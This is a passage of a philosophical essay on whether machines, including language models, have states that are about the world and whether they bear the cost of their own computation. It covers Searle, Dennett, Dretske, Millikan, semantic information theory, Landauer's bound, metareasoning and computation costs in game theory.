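The best-known argument that computers are like maps comes from the American philosopher John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). His target was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man stormed out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger was burnt, the program could answer that he had not eaten it, although the story did not include this detail. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI held that such a program literally understood the story.

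Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room with piles of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which shapes to pass out when certain other shapes come in. The people outside call the shapes they send in "questions" and the ones he returns "answers", and the answers are as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word. One can set out the argument like this:

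1. A program consists of rules for manipulating symbols by their shape alone.
2. A person could follow any such rules without understanding the symbols.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding, or for any other form of intentionality.
4. A computer running the program has nothing relevant that the person in the room lacks.
5. So the computer's symbols are about something only for the people who program and use it.

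The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that the 1980 paper does not directly support the argument's step from understanding to intentionality in general. A frog's visual system might contain a state that is about flies even if frogs understand nothing. So the man's failure to understand the stories does not by itself show that no state in the room is about anything.

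Searle's conclusion does not rule out thinking machines. He thought that brains are machines, and that an artificial one could think if it had the same causal powers. He objected to the idea that the program alone is enough, since the same program could run on a system of water pipes. His view, like the cost condition, implies that knowing a machine's program completely would not settle whether its states are about anything.

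Many computer scientists replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This answer assumes that a man understands whatever any system inside him understands, which his opponents deny. Searle's better argument was that a stomach also takes things in, processes them and passes them on, and somebody could describe it as running a program. Anyone who says the room understands therefore needs a reason not to say the same of the stomach.

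Other critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle imagined himself inside the robot, receiving symbols that, unknown to him, came from the camera, and sending out symbols that moved the arms. He would still be manipulating symbols by their shapes, without knowing what they meant. But no single neuron understands what its firing is about either. Whether a state is about something may depend on how it arose and what it does for the whole system, rather than on whether any component understands it. Searle did point out that the robot reply concedes that a program alone is not enough, since it adds causal relations with the world.

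### Dennett in Panama

Dennett accepted that the intentionality of artefacts is derived, but denied that people have any other kind. He argued for this in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) with the example of a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. Inserting a quarter puts the machine into a state that might be interpreted as "this is a quarter". If a metal slug produces the same state, that counts as a mistake only because the machine's owners want quarters.

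Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. The quarter-balboas that Panama minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, size and metal as quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The machine accepts them too. Nothing inside it has changed, but quarter-balboas are now the right coins and quarters count as slugs. According to Dennett, if the local Pepsi franchise chose the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance of one is correct, but if the machine arrived by accident, that first acceptance means nothing.

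Most philosophers would agree about the drinks machine, so Dennett moved on to a harder case. In it, you want to see the year 2401, so you have yourself frozen in a capsule inside a giant robot. For four centuries the robot must find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots without your help. It will form its own plans, some of which you would hate. Dennett argued that if the robot's intentionality is merely derived because it exists to protect you, then so is ours, because on Richard Dawkins's view our bodies are survival machines for our genes, which cannot represent anything. He concluded that there is no original intentionality. He thought that when the evidence about a state's function supports two interpretations equally well, there is no further fact about what the state means.

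This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that being designed is enough to make a system's intentionality derived. But it uses "derived" in two senses. A map gets its meaning from people whose thoughts are already about Lisbon, whereas genes have no thoughts to pass on. If aboutness can come from a process that contains none, then the first states to have it did not get it from anyone, which is what most people wanted from original intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) requires that a theory explaining original intentionality through functions not use functions that depend on somebody's intentions.

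### Learning and selection

Any theory of what a state is about has to allow for error. If a state were about whatever causes it, mistakes would be impossible. Suppose a small fox causes Joan to believe that there is a cat in the garden. On this view, her belief is about cats or small foxes, since either can cause it, and so it is true.

Fred Dretske's solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, was to separate carrying information from having the function of carrying it:

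```
R indicates C:   C is the case, and P(C | R) = 1 under normal background conditions
R represents C:  R has the function of indicating C
```

A state cannot indicate something false, but it can fail to perform its function, which for Dretske comes from learning. Suppose a rat gets food by pressing a lever, but only when a light is on. Some state in the rat's brain already indicates the light, but at first it has no effect on lever pressing. Training makes this state a cause of pressing *because* it indicates the light. The state now has the function of indicating the light, so if something triggers it when the light is off, the rat misrepresents its surroundings. What the state indicates also helps explain the rat's behavior, whereas a meaning that existed only for an observer would not.

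A machine that learns could therefore have states with meanings of their own. Dretske told Dennett that he thought people could build an artefact that *acquired* original intentionality, but not one that had it at the moment of creation. Jerry Fodor objected that the theory needs a sharp line between the learning period, when the meaning is still forming, and the later period, when mistakes are possible, and he questioned whether anything marks that line. The theory also rules out innate beliefs. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learned anything about eggs, and Dretske accepted that it has no beliefs about them.

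Ruth Millikan's theory handles the cuckoo better because it bases meaning on a history of selection. A heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping blood. Millikan distinguishes a sign's producer from its consumer, the system that responds to it. In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau illustrates this with monkeys that run into the trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls mean leopard, eagle and snake because the listeners' responses help them survive when those predators are present.

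A frog snaps at any small dark moving spot, including a lead pellet thrown by an experimenter. Snapping helped its ancestors only when the spot was food, so on this approach the signal that triggers the snap means food, and it is wrong when the spot is a pellet. Dretske worried that such readings put too much into the signal, which might mean only "small dark moving spot", in which case it was accurate about the pellet. Dennett answered that there may be nothing more to find out about what the signal means. Functions can also come from processes other than natural selection. Millikan allows that a new item can get its function from the mechanism that produced it, and other philosophers add learning, so a machine's states can have functions even if the machine has no ancestors.

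### A duplicate and a trained network

Both theories make content depend on the past, which has a strange consequence. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles a perfect physical copy of a living person. The copy, known as Swampman, speaks English, asks the way to the station and sets off. But he has no history of learning or selection, so on either theory his words and thoughts are about nothing, and on the standard theory of action he is not walking to the station on purpose.

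Some defenders accept this. Nicholas Shea, who has a more recent theory of content, accepts part of it. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), he concedes that a newly formed Swampman would not have settled content. But his theory allows a state to get content by helping to keep an individual system going, so Swampman could presumably acquire some as he began to feed himself and avoid traffic. That seems more plausible than saying his speech would be meaningless for his whole life, although it is still hard to believe that when he first asked for directions to the station, his words were not about the station.

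Engineers routinely copy a trained neural network's weights onto thousands of chips. On a history-based theory, these copies differ from Swampman because each gets its structure from the trained original, much as a newborn's heart gets its function from earlier hearts. A network would be like Swampman if its random initial weights happened to match those of a trained model exactly. It would respond to every prompt in the same way as the trained model, yet on this theory none of its states would be about anything. Fodor's question about the whistle is easier to answer for many networks than for rats, because engineers stop the training at a definite time and fix the weights.

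It is harder to say what the trained network's states are about. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies Shea's account of success, in which an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the disposition that produced it. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict how a piece of text continues. Success is then a correct prediction, which suggests that the model's states are about text. A state could be about Paris only if its correspondence to the city, and not just to the word "Paris", helped explain why the predictions succeeded. The same problem arises for the frog, whose state could be about the dark spot or about the food.

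### Information that keeps a system in existence

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) offers a theory of meaningful information that ignores a system's history, so that it can apply to any system, including protocells and synthetic organisms that natural selection never shaped. Information theory normally measures how strongly two systems are correlated, whether or not the correlation matters to either of them. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose that the meaningful part of this information is the part a system needs to continue existing.

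Call the system X and its environment Y, and let them interact from time 0 to time τ. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure how well the system is keeping itself in existence by its viability, which they define as negative entropy:

```
viability:             V = −S(X_τ) = Σ p(x) log p(x)

value of information:  ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

semantic information:  the smallest I(X_0 ; Y_0) that any partial
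                       scrambling can leave while keeping V unchanged

semantic efficiency:   semantic information / actual I(X_0 ; Y_0)
```

Here p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x at time τ, S is entropy and I is mutual information, the number of bits each side carries about the other. Entropy is high when the system could be in any of very many states. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange the atoms of an *E. coli* make a living bacterium, so the bacterium must keep its entropy low to stay alive.

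To scramble the information, one breaks the correlation between system and environment at the start, leaves everything else alone and lets events run. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe three cases:

- Someone swaps rocks between fields. A year later the rocks are no more likely to have crumbled to dust than if they had stayed put, so their information about their surroundings has almost no value.
- Someone moves hurricanes to other places with warm ocean below and cool air above. An hour later they are in much the same condition as hurricanes left alone. A hurricane needs a flow of energy to exist, unlike a rock, but it doesn't need information about where it is.
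- Someone moves birds that have hidden food for the winter to random places in the forest. Their memories no longer match the hiding places, and more of them die within the year. The information in those memories had a high value.

The total value does not show *which* information matters. To find out, one partially scrambles the information by merging some states of the environment, so that the system can no longer tell them apart. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of a simulated creature in a row of five locations. The food is equally likely to be in any of the five, and the creature starts in the middle and knows exactly where the food is. It can eat from one location away, so if the food is at 2, 3 or 4, it can eat at once, and it does not matter which of the three it is.

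```
information it has:      log2 5 ≈ 2.32 bits
information it needs,
for {1}, {2,3,4}, {5}:   2 × 0.2 × log2(1/0.2) + 0.6 × log2(1/0.6) ≈ 1.37 bits
semantic efficiency:     1.37 / 2.32 ≈ 0.59
```

The theory also defines the content of each internal state as the probabilities of the different environments given that state, after removing correlations that don't affect survival. A state that an engineer would label "food at 2" turns out to mean "food at 2, 3 or 4, with equal probability". This answer is more principled than any available for the frog, because the content includes exactly the distinctions that affect survival.

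The account of error is less satisfying. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that a system misrepresents the world when its information has negative value, as when a mutant bacterium senses food and swims away from it. This definition fits a creature that always gets things wrong better than one that makes a single mistake, such as a frog that snaps at a pellet.

The birds' memories are stored semantic information, since they exist at the start. The theory has a second measure, observed semantic information, for cases like a bacterium that keeps sampling the water as it swims. This measure replaces mutual information with transfer entropy, which is the information that the environment's present state adds about the system's next state, beyond what the system's present state already provides.

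Kolchinsky and Wolpert also compare the value of information with the energy needed to acquire it. Suppose a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places, and the system has time to visit only one. Learning which place takes one bit of information, and acquiring a bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Without that bit, the system misses the hamburger half the time and loses 500,000 joules on average. In the five-location world, the value of the information is 22.1 bits of viability, or about 9.5 bits of viability for every bit of information the creature has. But they stress that the energy actually used to acquire the information may come from the environment or from someone who sets the system up. So information can be meaningful to a system that did not supply the energy to acquire it, and the theory does not by itself support the cost condition.

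### A forager with a faulty sensor

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory to a simulated forager moving on a two-dimensional plane. The forager burns fuel at a constant rate and dies when it runs out. It moves in a straight line until its sensor detects food within four units, then turns towards the food and keeps going. It collects any food within one unit of itself. The paper measures viability by expected lifetime instead of entropy.

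They then added noise to the sensor, so the forager turned in a random direction within a certain angle of the food. A noise level η of 0 means perfect aim, and 1 means a completely random direction. Each detection gives the forager log2(1/η) bits about where the food is. They ran ten thousand simulations at each of two hundred noise levels.

At first the noise made almost no difference, because a forager that aims slightly wrong still passes within reach of the food. The critical level depends only on the collecting distance r and the sensing distance R:

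```
critical noise:      η_c = (1/π) arcsin(r/R) = (1/π) arcsin(1/4) ≈ 0.08
semantic threshold:  log2(1/η_c) ≈ 3.6 bits per detection
```

The threshold of 3.6 bits corresponds to an aiming error of up to about 14 degrees either way. With larger errors the forager sometimes misses its target, and its expected lifetime drops steeply. Each bit of precision adds the most to its lifetime near the threshold and almost nothing beyond it. The threshold stayed the same when Sowinski and colleagues changed the forager's speed, and when they had it search by wandering at random or by mixing long and short trips.

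The result shows that the theory can identify a definite amount of meaningful information in a system with a body and a fuel supply. But the forager uses fuel to move and not to compute. Its fuel falls at the same rate whether the sensor is perfect or useless, and a university's computing cluster did all the processing. Sowinski and colleagues suggest adding the thermodynamic cost of information in future work.

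### Which boundary, and for how long?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that their theory's results depend on choices made by the person applying it, including where to draw the line between system and environment, what timescale to use and what initial probabilities to assume. For example, a bird's memory of where it stored food has no value over one minute, which is too short for the bird to starve, or over a thousand years, by which time it would be dead with or without the memory. They also state that the scientist chooses the viability function, whereas Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as something the system itself determines. The scientist chooses how to measure viability, and the system's dynamics then determine how it scores on that measure.

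To remedy this, Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose choosing the boundary, timescale and starting probabilities that maximise semantic information, and calling a system an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of this information. This is the kind of principle for selecting a frame that Abel and colleagues left open. Kolchinsky and Wolpert did not do this search, and it is unclear which of their measures one should maximise.

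These choices matter a lot for a language model. Suppose the system is the model and the servers it runs on. While a user asks about a rash, much of what the network computes correlates with the rash. Swapping prompts between users would scramble this correlation, so the person with the rash might get advice about mortgages. That answer would be useless, but the servers would still be running as before an hour later. Measured over an hour, the model therefore has no semantic information, even if its answers are good.

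Over a year, a model that always answered somebody else's question would lose its customers, and the company would switch it off. On that timescale, the model's information has value for its survival. The same is true of a thermometer, because its owner would throw it away if its readings had nothing to do with the temperature. A measure that counts survival through the satisfaction of owners will find meaningful information in nearly every useful tool, though most people would say that the meaning in such tools is derived. One could instead draw the boundary around the whole company, which uses the model's answers to earn the money that pays for electricity. That system has plenty of semantic information, but the company is then a better candidate for an agent than the model.

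Negative entropy is also an awkward measure of survival for a computer. If an operator wipes a disk by setting every bit to zero, its contents have the lowest possible entropy, but the model is gone. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that low entropy does not guarantee that a system can still maintain itself. They mention an alternative measure, the probability that the system is in a state from which it can maintain itself, but someone then has to specify those states. Biology narrows the options for a bacterium, but it isn't obvious whether a model's survival means that the servers keep running, that a copy of the weights exists or that a particular conversation continues.

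### Keshet's case against language models

On any of these theories, fluent conversation is weak evidence that a machine's states are about anything. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare the impression of a mind behind a chatbot's words to seeing a face in a cloud, and add that better performance may only strengthen the impression. Evidence of what a model's states are about has to come from how those states arose and what they do.

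Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes such an argument as part of a case that language models are not morally responsible. He holds that responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to things. This requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own, and he holds that language models have neither. His main example of derived intentionality is a thermometer that reads 22°C. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning, but it hasn't made a mistake in the way that someone who wrongly believes there is a dog in the yard has.

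Keshet gives several reasons for grouping language models with the thermometer. Their training rewards them for predicting text, not for truth or understanding. They learn how words relate to other words without access to what the words stand for, which is Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem. Models that also take in images often neglect the image and rely on patterns in text. Models that reason step by step still generate one token at a time from a learned distribution, so the extra steps add no understanding.

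The argument from the training objective would also imply that animals' states aren't about anything. Natural selection rewards reproduction, not truth, but if Millikan is right, it still produced signals that are about leopards. A state's relation to the world must help explain why selection or training kept that state. The neglect of images doesn't settle the question either. A model that describes a dog where there is none gives poor evidence of seeing, but many philosophers hold that representation requires the possibility of error.

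Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) give the best reply to the grounding argument in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Language models compute with vectors (lists of numbers) rather than the symbols Searle and Harnad had in mind, but one can still ask what connects the vectors to the world. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) lists several possible meanings of "grounding", including a link to the senses and a link to the things one refers to. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only the second link matters here, and that a body or a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. They think a system needs the right causal history, and that some language models have one, especially those trained further on human feedback.

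In this kind of training, the model generates answers, people or a second model that imitates them judge the answers, and the training strengthens whatever produced the better ones. Keshet writes that models sample their own outputs only after training, which is true of the first stage but not of this one. If a model says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, reviewers who know where it is mark the answer down, and the weights change. If this happens often enough, the model comes to have certain states partly because they track where things really are. This is close to Dretske's example of the rat, with the reviewers controlling the reward.

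People can cause a state to acquire a function without its meaning depending on how they interpret it. An experimenter decided when the rat would get food, but we don't conclude that the rat's representation of the light belongs to the experimenter. Likewise, the meaning of a model's states isn't borrowed from reviewers just because their beliefs set the standard. A more serious worry is that reviewers reward what they believe or like, so the model's states might be about what reviewers will approve of and not about the tower. Feedback from whether code runs would be less open to this worry, because it doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion.

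Even if the reply succeeds, it shows only that a model's states are about something, not that the model is committed to anything. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), which is sympathetic to the idea that feedback can ground a model's words, points out that the ability to refer to something does not imply an intention to assert, persuade or deceive. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that without such intentions, at least implicit ones, the model's sentences have no meaning of their own. This is more of a problem for the sentences than for the internal states, since a rat can represent a light without intending to tell anyone about it. The other half of Keshet's case, which concerns commitment, remains unanswered. He gives the example of a model that maintains in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, justifies breaking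 them in another, and cannot reconcile the two. Its states may well be about promises in both conversations, but it has not committed itself to keeping any.

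## What computation costs and who pays for it

A machine could have states that are about the world and still not act. The two-part proposal also requires it to bear the cost of running its own algorithms. How demanding this requirement is depends on what computation costs and what counts as bearing that cost.

### Landauer's bound

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always produces heat. Suppose a memory holds one bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0. Two possible states of the memory have become one, so its entropy has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall on average, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. At temperature T, this requires a minimum amount of heat:

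```
heat per erased bit  ≥  kT ln 2
                     ≈  1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693
                     ≈  2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature
```

The bound applies to every operation that loses information about its input. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so an output of 0 doesn't determine the input. Swapping 0 and 1 loses no information, so the bound doesn't apply. *Approaching Landauer's Bound In A Spin-Encoded Quantum Computer* (2023) cites an experiment in which reversible operations like this gave off much less heat than the bound. In principle a computer could avoid erasing anything, but it would have to keep all its intermediate results or run the computation backwards to get rid of them.

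In *Information and thermodynamics* (2015), Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto describe an experiment that came close to the minimum. They stored one bit in the position of a glass bead, two thousandths of a millimetre across, in water. A laser switched rapidly between two points, which stood for 0 and 1, and held the bead at one of them. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser so that the bead could cross, moved the water to drag the bead to the 0 side wherever it had started, and turned the laser up again. They did this a few hundred times for each setting and averaged the heat released.

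For very slow erasure, the curve fitted to the results levels off at 0.72 kT, close to the predicted bound of 0.693 kT. Faster erasure produced more heat. On the fitted curve, a five-second drag produces about 3.3 times the bound, and a thirty-second drag about 1.4 times. In some single runs the bead gave off less heat than the bound because random jolts from the water happened to help, so the bound holds only on average. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports heat consistent with the same bound in tiny magnetic islands, which are closer to a practical memory than a bead in water.

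Ordinary chips use far more energy than Landauer's bound, partly because they work so fast. They also have to be reliable, so a chip stores each bit with enough energy that random thermal motion will almost never flip it. For example, a wire with a capacitance of one femtofarad, charged to 0.7 volts, stores about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, or 85,000 times Landauer's bound. An ordinary circuit turns this energy into heat when it discharges the wire.

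Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. This includes cooling and idle machines but not training. At Landauer's bound, 864 joules would be enough to erase about 3 × 10²³ bits. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses the same amount of energy in about 43 seconds. The comparison is rough, since a brain uses nearly as much energy during daydreaming, and a model that reasons at length before answering uses far more than the median. But it suggests that the energy use of the two doesn't differ by many orders of magnitude.

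### Spending, counting and depending

A pocket calculator erases bits and gives off heat, and so does a thermostat with a chip in it. Using energy for computation therefore doesn't distinguish agents from other computers.

Some recent work draws broader conclusions from the physics. Li (2026) argues in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* that Landauer's principle limits how complex an agent's changes of state can be, which forces any agent in a complicated world to develop discrete symbols. But a brain using 20 watts at room temperature could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second without exceeding Landauer's bound. It is hard to see how such a loose limit could force a brain to do anything in particular. Fagan (2026) proposes in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* to measure intelligence by how much goal-directed work a system does per unit of information it irreversibly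 processes. This measure could rank systems by efficiency, but someone must first specify the goal, so it doesn't explain what makes a goal the system's own.

If the cost condition is to exclude anything, "bearing a cost" has to mean more than using energy. It could mean any of three things:

- *Spending* the cost: the system uses the energy that its computation requires.
- *Counting* the cost: the system takes the cost of computing into account when it chooses what to do, including whether to go on computing.
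- *Depending* on the cost being met: the system will not continue to exist, or to function, unless something meets the cost.

A system can meet one of these senses without meeting the others. A student in an exam keeps track of how long each question takes, but the student's survival doesn't depend on finishing in time. A robot that must recharge itself depends on reaching the socket, even if its program has no step for deciding how much computing to do on the way. A desktop computer also stops in a power cut, so the third sense should probably also require that the system's own activity help to supply the energy it needs. The company that runs a language model pays for the electricity its chips use, but that doesn't show whether the model takes that energy into account or depends on it.

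Whether a machine depends on the resources it uses to compute matters most to people who think that an agent must maintain itself. The mathematics of counting the cost of computation is more developed, because economists and computer scientists needed it for practical reasons long before anyone proposed such counting as a mark of agency.

### When it pays to think

Choosing how much to reason, and about what, is called metareasoning. The basic idea is to weigh a computation's expected benefit against the time and resources it uses. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces this idea to 1968, when Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they should improve the eventual decision. Good wanted to use it to control search in a chess program. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later worked it out in detail.

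Suppose a system must choose between A, which is worth 10, and B, which is worth either 0 or 16 with equal chance. It can choose now, or first compute what B is worth.

```
choose now:       max(10, ½ × 0 + ½ × 16)  =  max(10, 8)  =  10
find out first:   ½ × 10 + ½ × 16                         =  13
gain from finding out, before its cost                    =   3
```

If B turns out to be worth 0, the system takes A and gets 10. Otherwise it takes B and gets 16. Finding out B's value is therefore worthwhile only if doing so uses up less than 3. If it uses up 4, a system that always finds out first gets 9 on average and would do better to take A immediately.

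Working out B's value helps only if the answer could change the system's choice. If B were worth either 0 or 9, the system would still be quite uncertain about B, but it should take A in either case, so it would gain nothing by finding out.

In general, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of computing. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives Russell and Wefald's full definition, which also accounts for the best computations that might follow. A system that follows this definition computes until no computation has positive value, then acts.

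It is usually impractical to work out everything that might follow a step of a search, so Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, valued each step as if it were the last. Their program for the board game Othello soundly beat a standard search program that judged positions in the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

They also showed that this shortcut fails in general. Suppose A is still worth 10, but B is now the sum of two unknown parts, each worth 0 or 6. Learning one part can never change the choice, because B would still be worth at most 9 on average. A system that considers only one step ahead will therefore never look at either part. But if both parts are 6, B is worth 12, so at a cost of 0.1 for each part, the system should look at the first part, and then at the second if the first is 6.

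Hay and colleagues proved that an ideal reasoner performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. In the first example, if working out B took several steps at 0.5 each, the average number of steps could not exceed six.

There is no such limit on a single decision. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one time in three or two times in three. To find out which, the reasoner runs simulations of the second option that each take little computation. If the simulated successes and failures keep cancelling out, it knows no more than when it started. It can't recover the computation it has already used, so another simulation is again worth running. An ideal reasoner will therefore occasionally use more computation on a decision than the decision was worth.

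### The best program for a given machine

Metareasoning is itself a computation. The system had to do some arithmetic to decide whether to find out about B, and in a real problem this can be harder than the original choice. If it should also decide whether that arithmetic is worth doing, there is no obvious place to stop. People avoid some of the work by forming intentions and not reopening the question, but they still have to decide when to form them.

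Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the regress by evaluating programs instead of single decisions. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that a machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must do as well as any other in a given class of environments. Any such program is bounded-optimal.

```
l_opt  =  the program l with the highest V(l, M, E),
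          among all programs that machine M can run

V(l, M, E)  =  expected utility of what happens when
               M runs l in the environments E
```

No program can play perfect chess on an ordinary computer under tournament rules, because it would run out of time. But some program that fits on that computer must have the best expected score, even if nobody knows which.

Russell and Subramanian's example of such a machine is a mail sorter, which reads the address on each letter and has to send it to a bin before the next letter arrives. Suppose it can use three procedures, with the numbers from one of their calculations:

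| Procedure | Running time | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

If the machine always has eight seconds, it should run the slow procedure, and if it always has six, the medium one. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, the slow procedure on its own finishes in time only three times in ten, for an average reward of 0.21. Running all three in order and using the best answer available when time runs out raises the average reward to 0.25.

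A sorter built this way uses its time very well, but it doesn't calculate whether any computation is worth the time it takes. It runs three procedures in a fixed order because someone worked out beforehand that this would be worthwhile. Bounded optimality therefore describes how well a system fits its resources, and leaves open whether the system or its designer worked out how to use them. It also leaves open whether the goal is the system's own or the designer's. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as "external to the agent and its environment", since it states the problem that the designer has to solve.

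Natural selection could produce the same kind of fit without anything in the organism representing the resources its processing uses. If *E. coli* reacts to food with about as much chemical processing as is good for it, this may be because lineages that used more or less left fewer descendants.

### The cost of departing from a default

Other theorists measure the cost of a decision by how much information it takes to make it. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start from a default policy, meaning the probabilities with which a system would choose each action if it did no thinking. Thinking changes these probabilities, and the system pays according to how far they move:

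```
maximise:   Σ p(x) U(x)  −  (1/β) Σ p(x) ln [ p(x) / p₀(x) ]

result:     p(x)  =  p₀(x) e^(βU(x)) / Z

p₀ = default policy      p = policy after thinking
U  = utility             Z = whatever makes the p(x) add up to 1
```

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the divergence of the new policy from the default, weighted by 1/β. When β is very large, the penalty on thinking is close to zero and the system always picks the best action, but when β is near zero, the penalty is so large that the system sticks to its default.

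Suppose a system has two actions with utilities 1 and 0, and by default chooses each half the time. With β = 1, it chooses the better action with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, which is also its expected utility. Subtracting the divergence from the default, 0.11, leaves 0.62. Keeping to the default would give 0.5, and always choosing the better action would give only 0.31, because the divergence would be 0.69. On this account, then, preventing some mistakes takes more computation than it is worth.

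The default matters as much as the price:

| β | Default probability of the better action | Probability after thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

In the last row, a system with a bad habit still chooses the worse action about three times in four, although it is no worse at thinking than the system in the second row.

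Ortega and Braun give a physical reason for measuring cost this way. They imagine a piston pushing a single, freely moving molecule into the top part of a box. If that part is a fraction p of the box, the work needed is at least −kT ln p. For half the box, this minimum equals Landauer's bound. Setting a coin to heads or closing a door also fixes information but takes more energy per bit, which the factor 1/β accounts for.

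The connection to Landauer is exact in one case. Bérut and colleagues give a lower bound on the heat released by an erasure that succeeds only some of the time. If the probability of success is 0.73, the minimum heat is 0.11 kT, and the divergence in the example is also 0.11.

However, this measure ignores most of what people mean by computation. Suppose a system must press one of two buttons depending on whether a number is prime, and by default it presses each with equal probability. The measure assigns 0.69/β to pressing the correct button with certainty, whether the number has two digits or two thousand. It depends only on how much the answer changes what the system does, and leaves out the work of finding the answer.

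A system can also obey the rule without counting anything. Ortega and Braun took their mathematics from statistical physics, where the same formula describes how gas molecules spread out. Air gets thinner with height exactly as it would if each molecule were trading a preference for low places against the cost of staying there. Yet Barandiaran and colleagues used a gas in a container as their clearest example of something that is not an agent. If the cost condition requires counting, the cost has to play some part in how the system reaches its decision, and a formula that fits the system's behaviour isn't enough to show that it does.

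### Games in which thinking costs something

Traditional game theory assumes that computation is free. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, use a one-player game to show how strange this assumption is. You receive a large odd number and must either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining earns $1. If computation is free, you should always work out the answer, however long the number is. But once the number is long enough, the computing power needed costs more than the extra dollar a right answer earns, so a sensible player declines.

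In one game-theoretic framework, each player chooses a program instead of a move. What a player receives depends on what all the programs do and on how complex each one is, where complexity could mean running time, memory use or length. A player may also care about the complexity of other players' programs, for example if the player wants only to finish sooner than a rival.

Subtracting a charge for computation from players' payoffs can leave a game without an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by switching alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the usual equilibrium is for both players to choose evenly at random. Suppose the charge is slightly higher for randomising than for always playing the same move. Against a player who randomises evenly, always playing rock does just as well before the charge and incurs a smaller one, so neither player will randomise. But if one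 player always plays rock, the other should always play paper, the first should then switch to scissors, and so on without end. Halpern and Pass think this may help explain why championship players don't choose evenly at random.

Computation costs can also create an equilibrium that would not otherwise exist. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect lose 3 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other loses 5. When both know how many rounds they will play, the best strategy under standard theory is to defect throughout, yet people often cooperate. The theory's reasoning is that defection is best in the last round, so players gain nothing by cooperating in the round before, and the same argument applies to every earlier round.

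The simple program tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the opponent did last. The best reply to it is to cooperate until the final round and then defect, which gains 2 points. A program must track the round number to do this, which takes memory. In a game of twenty rounds where each round's points count for 90 per cent of the previous round's, the final defection is worth 2 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.24 points. If using that memory takes a quarter of a point off a player's score, the player does better without it, and two players using tit for tat are in equilibrium.

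The players' strategies depend on who loses utility by using memory. If only one player does, that player plays tit for tat, and the other cooperates until the final round and then defects. Halpern and Pass suggest testing the explanation by showing people a counter of the remaining rounds to see if they defect more. Such a test is important because one can, as they acknowledge, use the framework to explain almost any behaviour by supposing that switching to something else would lose the player a lot of utility.

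In these models, running a program lowers a player's payoff, but finding out which program is best does not. Tit for tat does not calculate whether its use of memory is worthwhile. The player did that when choosing it, just as the designer did for the mail sorter.

### Do reasoning models match effort to difficulty?

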